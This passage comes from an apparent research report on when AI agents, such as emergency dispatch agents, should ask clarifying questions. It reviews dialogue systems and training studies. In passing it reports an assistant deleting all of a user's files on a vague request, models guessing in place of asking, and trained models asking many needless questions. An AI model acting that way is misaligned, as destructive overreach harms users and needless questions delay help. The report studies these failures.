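| Start CPR | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Withhold CPR | 50 | 0 | 30 |
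| Ask first | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

A perfect answer would save only 0.4, while the delay from asking would lose 0.6, so the agent should tell the caller to start CPR. It can ask about breathing once compressions have begun, when the question no longer delays them. Similarly, under the Los Angeles protocol, a vague answer about breathing was itself a reason to start CPR.

The agent is less sure about CPR than about the address, but only the address is worth asking about. Whether to ask therefore depends on the harms involved as well as on how unsure the agent is. The CPR result is also sensitive to the invented numbers. If the question took half as long and did half the harm, that harm would be 0.3 and the question would be worth asking. It would also be worth asking with the original delay and harm if the probability that he needed CPR were below one half.

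A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does. It also has no value if the caller would give the same answer whichever situation is true. For example, a caller who hears "breathing" as "bleeding" will say yes if the patient is bleeding, whether or not the patient is breathing.

### Confidence thresholds

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, the telephone agents that preceded language models, constantly had to decide whether to ask for clarification because speech recognition was so unreliable. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, distinguish non-understandings, where the system detects that it has failed to interpret what the caller said, from misunderstandings, where it interprets the caller wrongly and usually doesn't detect the error.

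One study examined 449 conversations with RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. In its statistical model of which bookings succeeded, misunderstandings had 2.24 times the negative effect of non-understandings. A system can therefore benefit from rejecting a doubtful interpretation and trying again. RoomLine did this whenever its confidence score, a number from 0 to 1, was too low. In the part of the study analysed for this, rejections raised the share of turns treated as not understood from 10.1% to 17.2%, but about 40% of the rejected interpretations had been right.

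A system can confirm what it heard instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. An explicit confirmation is a separate question, such as "Did you say Boston?" An implicit confirmation includes the information in the next question, as in "Flying from Boston... where would you like to go?" Swedish emergency operators do much the same when they offer a candidate understanding or show their understanding in passing.

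*Error awareness and recovery in conversational spoken language interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) describes the usual policy, in which the system accepts information with a very high score, confirms it implicitly at a slightly lower score and explicitly at a lower score still, and rejects the rest. Explicit confirmation takes an extra turn but usually gets a simple yes or no. Implicit confirmation saves that turn by repeating the information within the next question, but a caller who hears the wrong city has to correct it, answer the question, or try to do both.

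Designers often chose the cut-offs by intuition. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, instead calculated them from the costs of each action, using conversations between 16 people and a system that guided them through a simulated city. Skantze measured cost in syllables, because the total number spoken was the best predictor of how satisfied people were. Two of the formulas are:

cost of accepting = P(wrong) × *M*

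cost of explicit confirmation = P(right) × (*K*₁ + *F* × *R*) + P(wrong) × *K*₂

*M* is the number of syllables that a misunderstanding adds. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the lengths of the confirming exchange when the system is right and when it is wrong. *F* is the chance that the user fails to confirm something correct, and *R* is the number of syllables needed to recover the lost information.

With Skantze's measurements, the formulas give these ranges for the probability that the system heard correctly:

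| What the system heard | Reject | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a **mailbox**" | Below 11% | 11–76% | 76–83% | Above 83% |
| "I can see a **two** storey building" | Below 71% | Never | Never | Above 71% |
| "I want to go to an **ATM**" | Below 47% | 47–96% | Never | Above 96% |

A mention of a mailbox ruled out 78% of the user's possible locations, so it was worth confirming. A mention of two storeys ruled out only 12%, so accepting or forgetting that detail was more efficient than discussing it. A wrong destination added about 262 syllables, so the system should accept a destination without checking only if it is almost certain.

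Implicit confirmation is rarely the best choice in the table because users left 82% of incorrect confirmations uncorrected. Skantze suggests that people didn't recognise what the short phrases were for, partly because the system's intonation was unclear. If callers let a wrong address pass as often, saying "I'm sending them to fifteen Mill Lane" would leave an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.82 × 480, or about 79 seconds. Callers might object more often when they need an ambulance.

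Skantze had not yet tested whether the calculated cut-offs improved conversations. The costs also came from a system with hand-set cut-offs, and different cut-offs would change how people responded. Syllables would be a poor measure of cost in an emergency, where a short exchange can do more harm than a long one.

The best cut-off also depends on what the system has just asked. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, used the measured costs of errors to set different cut-offs for different points in a conversation. For RoomLine, Bohus calculated that the system should reject nothing after "How may I help you?", but should reject answers scoring below 0.61 when asking for details such as a start time. Based on old conversations, the model predicted that this would raise the success rate from 83% to 87%, but new conversations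 would be needed to confirm it.

### Asking about the task instead of the words

People who cannot make out what someone said don't always admit it. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze (2003) had eight people act as a dialogue system. Each guided a partner around a simulated campus but could not hear the partner, only read the output of speech recognition software, which showed less certain words in lighter grey. The guides replied aloud through a device that distorted their voices.

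The software got about 42% of words wrong, but the guides rarely misunderstood. They were good at recognising when the text was useless, and the pairs completed 80% of the tasks within ten minutes. After a non-understanding, the guides did one of three things about equally often:

- They said that they had not understood, for example "Please repeat what you said."
- They continued with the directions.
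- They asked a question about the task, such as "Do you see a wooden house in front of you?"

About two-thirds of the time, the guides gave no sign that they had missed anything. Only the task questions improved the guides' understanding of what the partner said next. Partners thought they had done worse when guides more often said they had not understood, but the number of non-understandings alone made no difference.

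The guides chose when to use each approach, so they may have asked task questions when they already had a good idea of where their partner was. Bohus and Rudnicky provide stronger evidence, because in half of their experiment RoomLine selected at random among ten responses to a non-understanding. Moving on to a different question worked best. For example, instead of asking again whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, the system could offer a particular room. The system understood the caller's next turn 64% of the time after moving on, compared with 34% after asking the caller to repeat.

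An emergency agent could use the same approach by asking "Can you see a church?" when it can't make out a street name. The question avoids the unclear name, and the answer narrows the location. But the caller may still believe that the agent understood the street name. The guides' partners in Skantze's study generally felt, wrongly, that the guides almost always understood them.

### Estimating whether a language model should ask

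A speech recogniser's confidence score cannot show whether the request itself is clear. Earlier methods for language models asked the model whether a question was ambiguous, or measured how much its guesses about the user's intention varied. Two methods from 2026 look at the possible answers to a request.

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, start from the idea that different models will give different answers to an unclear request. They have five models answer it, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

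E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all five models agree and about 0.50 if one disagrees. The method treats 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarification, so one dissenting model is enough.

Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information. If the two judgments conflict, a further model decides. The first two judgments conflicted on 52% of the requests that Yang and colleagues used for training, so disagreement among answers and missing information are evidently different things.

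To choose a question, the method generates three candidates with simulated replies, has the five models answer again after each reply, and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. Suppose three models interpret the man's "Mill Lane" as the one in Norton and two as the one in Weston, giving an entropy of 0.67. Asking "Which town?" would reduce it to 0, while asking "What number?" would leave it unchanged.

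This procedure takes up to 25 model calls for one request, so Yang and colleagues use it to prepare training examples for a smaller model, also called CLAIM, which decides in one call. They tested both the procedure and the smaller model on three collections of requests.

| Test | Requests that needed clarification | Correct decisions, full procedure | Correct decisions, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
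| ClariLM-test | 62% | 72% | 82% |
| IN3 | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 60% | 65% |

A system that always asked would score the percentage in the second column. The full procedure and the trained model both beat that score on ClariLM-test and, narrowly, on CLAMBER, but both fell slightly short on IN3. The evidence for choosing questions by entropy is stronger. On ClariLM-test, models trained with that step asked about the right missing detail 55% of the time, compared with 43% for models trained without it.

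Comparing answers from different models also flagged 73% of the IN3 requests as ambiguous, while comparing repeated answers from a single model flagged only 34%. A single model looks certain when it makes the same assumption every time. But different models can share an assumption too, and all five would give "fifty Mill Lane" if that was in the transcript.

*What Is a Clarification?* instead estimates how many valid answers a particular model knows. In its example about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films can't offer the user a choice. The method, CircleClar, works as follows:

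1. The model lists all the plausible answers, six times over.
2. For each distinct answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits.
3. The model answers each rewritten question ten times.
4. CircleClar keeps an answer if it comes back at least 60% of the time.

If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer. If two or more remain, it should ask the user which meaning they intended.

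The researchers tested four models on factual questions and database requests. CircleClar recovered the set of valid answers best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On 100 carefully checked questions, an average of 82% of the answers it kept for GPT-5.4-mini were valid, compared with 60% when the model listed the possibilities once. For the stronger GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 79%, so CircleClar hardly helped. CircleClar was the best overall at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. Most earlier methods of detecting ambiguity did little better than guessing.

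However, the test counts it as correct for a model to answer when it has information about only one possibility. If an agent's map is missing the Mill Lane in Weston, the agent will send the ambulance to Norton without asking which town the caller is in. A caller in Weston needs it to ask, even though its map shows only one Mill Lane.

While preparing the checked questions, the researchers also found that AmbigQA, the collection that Su and Cardie used, labels some clear questions as ambiguous. One asks for the latest version of the iPhone's software, and AmbigQA lists the versions from particular past years as alternatives. So some of the questions that models answered without asking for clarification in Su and Cardie's tests may not have needed it.

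Neither CLAIM nor CircleClar considers the delay caused by asking or the harm caused by a wrong guess. The address decision has an entropy of 0.50 and the CPR decision 0.67. Both are above CLAIM's cut-off, and the higher entropy makes the CPR decision look like the better reason to ask, although weighing delay against harm favors asking about the address. CircleClar also ignores how likely each meaning is, so an unlikely meaning can prompt a question as easily as a likely one.

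A developer could multiply the share of models that chose each answer by the harm a wrong answer would do. But if three out of five models choose Norton, that doesn't make it 60% likely that the caller is there, because all five are guessing from the same words. Only the caller or the phone's location can supply the missing fact.

### Who gets the extra questions

Estimating the value of a question requires accurate probabilities. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 80% of words scored 0.8 are correct. Even with calibrated scores, an agent that checks every detail scoring below 0.99 will ask more questions of callers whose accents the software recognises poorly. Each question may be worth the five seconds it takes, but these callers wait longer for help and may feel that the agent doubts them.

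Overconfident scores are more dangerous because the agent doesn't ask. Suppose the software gives house numbers a score of 0.995 but gets them right only 90% of the time when they're spoken in a particular accent. The agent calculates an expected loss of 0.005 × 480, or 2.4 seconds, and decides that a five-second question isn't worthwhile. The real expected loss is 0.1 × 480, or 48 seconds.

Non-native speakers had both problems with RoomLine, which used the same rejection threshold of 0.3 for everyone.

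| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 12 |
| Word error rate | 19.6% | 39.5% |
| Turns not understood | 13.4% | 25.2% |
| Turns misunderstood | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| Tasks completed | 85.2% | 44.1% |

When RoomLine accepted its interpretation of what a caller had said, that interpretation was wrong about 11% of the time for native speakers and 30% for non-native speakers. The threshold therefore rejected more of what non-native speakers said and still protected them less from undetected errors.

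These figures don't prove that the scores were overconfident for non-native speakers, because the accepted turns could have had lower but accurate scores that were still above 0.3. Researchers would have to compare the scores with the actual error rates for each accent. The non-native group was also small, and its members may have differed in vocabulary and grammar as well as accent.

RoomLine shows how scores can become unreliable when callers differ from those in the training data. Bohus explains that people in the earlier calls often made long requests that the system couldn't handle, so it learned to give long utterances low scores. In the later study, long replies usually made sense, but the system wrongly rejected 17.4% of the replies to open questions, compared with about 2% elsewhere. An accent that is rare in the training data could also make the scores too low or too high.

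A developer could set a separate threshold for each accent, but the agent could misidentify the caller's accent. For an address, it would be simpler to ask every caller to confirm. Asking is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below about 1%, and on a poor line the chance will rarely be that low, whatever the caller's accent.

Some callers would still need more attempts. In the part of the RoomLine study where the system chose its responses at random, it recovered from 39% of its non-understandings with non-native speakers. If each attempt to confirm an address had that chance of success, the agent would need about 2.5 attempts on average, which would take 13 seconds instead of 5. That is still much less than the 96 seconds at stake in the Mill Lane example. In the CPR example, 2.5 attempts would raise the expected harm of asking from 0.6 to 1.5, which further strengthens the case for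 starting compressions.

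## Can models be trained to ask better questions?

Researchers have trained language models to ask more clarifying questions and more useful ones, mostly in typed conversations with simulated users. Teaching models to ask only when they need to has been harder. This may be partly because chat models' existing training tends to reward replies that look complete.

### Why ordinary training may discourage questions

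Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare possible next replies in a conversation, and the model is trained to write replies like the ones they preferred. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so seldom ask clarifying questions.

Suppose a user asks who played Annie. One reply names the actress from the 1982 film, and another asks which version the user means. A rater comparing these replies can't see the answer that the question would have led to. A rater who was thinking of the 1982 film might not notice that the first reply was a guess.

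*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One model wrote it immediately, but its program also removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another model first asked what the user wanted. An automatic judge of helpfulness rated the program higher because it seemed more complete. When the researchers instead judged each reply by the conversation that followed, the question scored much higher.

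*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Shaikh and colleagues that RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions. But recent models differ greatly in how often they ask, so preference training evidently doesn't have to produce a model that never asks.

Several of the remedies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, a winner *w* and a loser *l*:

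loss = −log σ(β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)])

Here π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. Training reduces the loss by making the winner more likely, relative to the loser, than it was under the original model. The formula is the same for answers and questions, so whether the model learns to answer or to ask depends on which replies are labelled as winners.

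### Judging a question by the next turn

Zhang and colleagues changed how the labels come about. Their method works like this:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each wanting a different correct answer, reply to each question.
3. The model answers each user.
4. Each question or direct answer gets a score equal to the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer wins any tie.

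If three users have three versions of *Annie* in mind, naming the 1982 actress satisfies only one of them. Asking "Which version?" can satisfy all three if the model knows all three casts. When the user's question has only one meaning and the model knows the answer, answering directly is better than asking.

The training questions came from real Google searches. The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, about 60% of them ambiguous. The scores are F1 percentages, which measure how closely the answers the simulated users received matched the ones they wanted.

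| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with further training on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with further training on the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the next turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

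The single-reply ratings came from software trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons between single replies from various language models. These ratings improved Llama 2's questions but made little difference to the other two models, while looking one turn ahead helped all three.

The last row is less encouraging. Llama 2 asked for clarification on 56% of the questions, and its choices matched the human labels of which were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Choosing at random at the same rate would have matched 52.1%, and always asking would have matched about 60%. Zhang and colleagues point out that asking is useless if the model can't use the reply, so they also measured how well it recognised clear questions that it could answer correctly. It scored 61.9%, a modest improvement over the 55.4% for random choices.

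Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. But the simulated users knew the answers, so their replies could give hints even after the researchers threw out those that contained the answer. Someone who asks a search engine who played Annie doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints. A caller reporting an emergency does know the address, so in this respect the simulation may suit emergency calls better than web searches.

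### Learning what to ask

STaR-GATE trains a model to find out about the person it is helping. Andukuri and colleagues paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented people, such as an astrophysicist working in the Andes. This gave them 25,000 pairs for training and 500 for testing. For each pair, GPT-4 read the description of the person and wrote an ideal reply.

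The small Mistral model being trained saw only the request. It held ten short conversations with a larger model that played the person making the request. The researchers kept the conversation after which the original model assigned the highest probability to GPT-4's ideal reply. They then trained the original model to ask the questions from that conversation and write the reply that followed, and repeated the process with the improved model.

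After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's final replies better than the original model's in 72% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When two other models played the person, the figures were 65% and 62%.

Better questions account for only part of this improvement. When the original model wrote the final replies using the information the trained model had gathered, it won at most 57% of comparisons. The rest of the gain seems to come from learning to use the person's answers. Training on the questions alone made the model worse, because it lost the ability to reply and kept asking questions.

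The choice of ideal reply also affects what the model learns to ask. GPT-4's interview advice for the astrophysicist mentions that sailing calms her, so a question that uncovered her love of sailing could earn a reward. Such details may make the advice feel more personal, but a caller whose father is unconscious would not want to be asked about hobbies. An emergency version would need to reward only questions whose answers could change what the agent does.

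Andukuri and colleagues also used one small model, Llama 3 8B, for all three roles. After one round, it won 65% of comparisons with its original version, almost the same as when GPT-4 wrote the ideal replies (66%). The method therefore may not need a much stronger model to write those replies.

### Learning whether to ask

STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model to recognise requests that need no question. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed a method called ACT to teach a model when to ask and when to answer. They started with conversations that showed the right choice at each turn. For each turn, they had Google's Gemini write a reply that made the opposite choice, and used it as the rejected reply in a DPO pair.

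During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it makes the wrong choice, its reply becomes the new losing reply. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply wins only if the conversation reaches an acceptable answer. So a model can't earn a reward by asking at the right moment and then misusing what the user tells it.

In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, but the table gave different figures for 2018 and 2019. A model trained by imitation answered $909, the figure for 2019. The model trained with ACT asked, "Which year are you asking about?", learned that it was 2018, and correctly answered $1,305.

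The table shows results on this kind of financial question. The score for choosing whether to ask averages the F1 for asking and the F1 for answering. Ordinary DPO used a stronger model's replies as winners and a weaker model's replies as losers, whether they asked or answered.

| Training method | Conversations | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50 | 69.0% | 43.5% |
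| Ordinary DPO | 50 | 59.4% | 35.6% |
| ACT | 50 | 82.2% | 57.2% |
| Imitation | 250 | 86.9% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 250 | 87.7% | 57.4% |
| ACT | 250 | 89.6% | 62.0% |

ACT helped most when data was scarce. With 50 conversations, it beat imitation by 13 points at choosing whether to ask, but with 250 the difference was under 3 points. Practising the rest of the conversation mainly improved how the model used the user's reply. Without that practice, the score for choosing whether to ask fell by less than a point, while the score for answers after asking fell from 57.2% to 50.1%.

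Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 85.7% at choosing whether to ask when prompted with only ten examples and instructions to consider asking. But its answers after asking scored just 29.5%, so prompting taught it when to ask but not how to use the reply well.

The other two tasks show how much the results depend on the test. On questions about a passage of text, ordinary DPO with 250 conversations chose correctly between asking and answering 88.0% of the time, but its average F1 was only 46.8%. If 12% of the questions were ambiguous, a model that never asked would get exactly these scores. ACT raised the F1 to 53.3%, so it learned only a little about when to ask.

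On database requests, by contrast, models trained on 250 conversations chose correctly more than 99% of the time, whether they were trained by imitation or with ACT. The researchers had created the ambiguous requests by systematically altering clear ones, and the models probably learned to recognise the alterations, which were more regular than the ways in which callers are vague.

Reinforcement learning can reward both the choice to ask and the quality of the question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that gives the model separate credit for each. A model rewarded only for the quality of its questions asked useful ones, but not many. One rewarded only for the decision to ask found more of the ambiguous requests but asked less productive questions. Training with both rewards achieved an F1 of 79.5% on the full validation set of the financial questions,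 the best result so far on that test.

CIGAsk also worked on two other collections of questions with the same settings, although the researchers had to retrain the model on each. This shows that the training method carries over to new tasks, but a centre that trained an agent to ask about addresses couldn't assume that it would also ask well about symptoms. The researchers have so far tested the method only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

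### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM rewards a model for how a conversation turns out, whether it asks questions, makes suggestions or simply answers. For each possible reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They scored the resulting conversations and averaged the scores:

reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

The length is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets its weight. Another language model scored engagement from 0 to 1. A question therefore lowers the reward slightly by adding text, but raises it if the answer improves the result.

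Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with two untrained versions, one of which had instructions to ask questions.

| Task with simulated users | Untrained | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (similarity to the intended text) | 32.2% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

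The researchers report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two untrained versions. The gains were between 1.8 and 4 percentage points. They also report that the conversations were 46.3% more interactive, but a language model judged this too, and the training had rewarded something very similar.

A study with real people provides better evidence. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three versions of the assistant, without telling them which. People who used the trained version were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the plain untrained one. They spent 10.4% less time than that group, and 15.6% less than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. That assistant often asked unnecessary ones.

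Some of the complaints would be familiar to emergency callers. One person said the assistant that was told to ask questions repeated the same ones "over and over". Another said even the trained version asked for information they had already given.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit of asking for clarification would carry over to a new task. They took a model they had trained only on programming and gave it the same set of questions about passages of text that Chen and colleagues had used.

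| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on programming | 53% | 28% |

The habit carried over, but so did unnecessary questions. If 12% of the questions were ambiguous, as the results from Chen and colleagues suggest, then given 100 questions, the untrained model would seek clarification on about 2 ambiguous ones and 8 clear ones. The trained model would seek it on about 6 ambiguous ones and 24 clear ones. Either way, only about one in five of its clarifying questions was necessary. Training made the model ask three times as often without making it much better at choosing when to ask.

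### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the October 2026 revision is meant to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the revised Spec with the earlier text. Under the revised Spec, a model should respond to an ambiguous request by covering all the possible meanings where it can. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

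Covering every meaning is rarely practical on the phone. Checking is closer to what call-takers do, but a model advised to check must still decide when it is necessary.

Earlier versions of the Spec took a similar line. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, though it was only a guideline, a default that the context could override. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. This is sensible advice for a dispatcher too, since sending an ambulance depends on an assumption about the address.

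Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any suitable rule itself. Emergency centres, by contrast, use strict rules for the most important facts. Their protocols require call-takers to ask for the address however clear the situation seems.

A written instruction sets a goal that a model may not meet. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests that measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a "north star". *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying remains rare in practice, despite the many methods for teaching it.

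### Which of the call-takers' habits have models learned?

The training studies mostly reward a model for deciding to ask, or for asking a question that leads to a good answer. Call-takers also know how to phrase a question, what to do when it fails and when to leave it for later. In the table, "untested" means that none of the training or dispatch studies described so far tested the practice on its own, though other studies may have. The possible rewards are suggestions for how to train each practice.

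| Practice | Example | Possible reward | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only when necessary | Not asking "Is he breathing?" if the caller has just said no | A good outcome in fewer turns | Trained and tested |
| Offering a candidate understanding | "Fifty Mill Lane, five-zero?" | Mistakes caught before the agent acts | Trained and tested only as part of asking in general |
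| Rewording instead of repeating | "Is she awake?" after "Is she conscious?" has failed | Success at the second attempt | Untested |
| Asking one question at a time | "Is he awake?", then "Is he breathing?" | A full answer to each question | Tested by prompting only |
| Saying why one asks | "What's your number, in case we get cut off?" | Callers who answer without needing to hear the question again | Tested by prompting only |
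| Postponing | "Never mind the door code, is she breathing?" | Each fact obtained by the time someone needs it | Untested |

The evidence that explaining a question helps is especially weak. Physicians gave the dispatcher in the simulated emergency calls good ratings for explaining its questions, but there was no version without explanations to compare it with, so the ratings don't show whether the explanations helped.

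In the programming example, CollabLLM asked the user to confirm important choices before it wrote the program. The researchers measured the result of the whole conversation, not the effect of these confirmations. A developer who wanted an agent to read addresses back would have to measure that separately, because the agent could improve its average score without ever doing it.

Training an agent to postpone questions would require a different reward. CollabLLM's formula penalizes each extra word equally, whenever it comes in the conversation. In a cardiac arrest, asking for the door code does much more harm before CPR has begun than afterwards. A reward that accounted for this timing could teach an agent to ask the same questions in a better order.

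### Practising without real callers

The most obvious way to teach a model these practices is to train it on recordings of good emergency calls, but most centres can't simply give those recordings to a developer because they contain callers' names, addresses and medical details. Chen and colleagues mention privacy as one reason good conversational data is scarce in general. Their results with 50 conversations offer some hope that a centre could train a model on a small set of recordings kept on its own computers.

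Someone would still have to decide which questions in those calls were worth copying. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained on unreliable labels can learn to ask unnecessary questions. Real call-takers sometimes ask unnecessary questions too, or ask at the wrong moment, as with the phone number in the South African axe case. A model that imitated every call would learn these habits along with the good ones. Comparing the calls with what the ambulance crews found would help to separate good questions from bad, but would require even more private information.

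Simulated callers avoid the privacy problem but are usually too easy to talk to. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* acknowledges that its simulated user cooperates and answers accurately, and that CIGAsk has not been tested with noisier replies or real people. A frightened caller may answer a different question, say yes without hearing properly, or put the phone down to start CPR.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a simulated caller who is too helpful. In the Mill Lane example, with the agent 80% sure of the address, it could spend 5 seconds asking the caller to confirm it, or state it and rely on the caller to object. If the caller fails to correct a share *u* of wrong addresses, each of which wastes 480 seconds, the expected delay from relying on an objection is:

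0.2 × *u* × 480 = 96*u* seconds

If a simulated caller objects to every mistake the agent makes, *u*, the share of mistakes that callers miss, is zero, and the agent learns that it doesn't need to ask. But asking is better when callers miss more than about 5% of the mistakes, and the users of Skantze's simulated-city system missed far more than that.

Training on text adds another problem, because the model receives exactly what the simulated user wrote and never gets "fifty" when the user said "fifteen". Checking a number that looks clear then only makes the conversation longer, so a reward for short conversations will teach the model not to check. None of the training methods above uses speech, and all of them could have this effect. Some versions of Whisper were trained on regional British speech, and the Sahara system on African English, but they learned to transcribe speech, not to ask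 about words they might have misheard.

A developer could simulate mishearing by changing the caller's words before they reach the agent, then scoring the agent on the address the caller really gave. To make the errors realistic, the developer could have people with many different accents say invented addresses over a phone line, and use the speech recognition software's transcripts. Random word swaps would be a poor substitute because real errors depend on the caller's accent and the software. The recordings wouldn't expose anyone's emergency call, though calm readers are easier to transcribe than people asking for help. The caller's replies to the agent's questions should also pass through the software, because it can get "one-five" wrong too.
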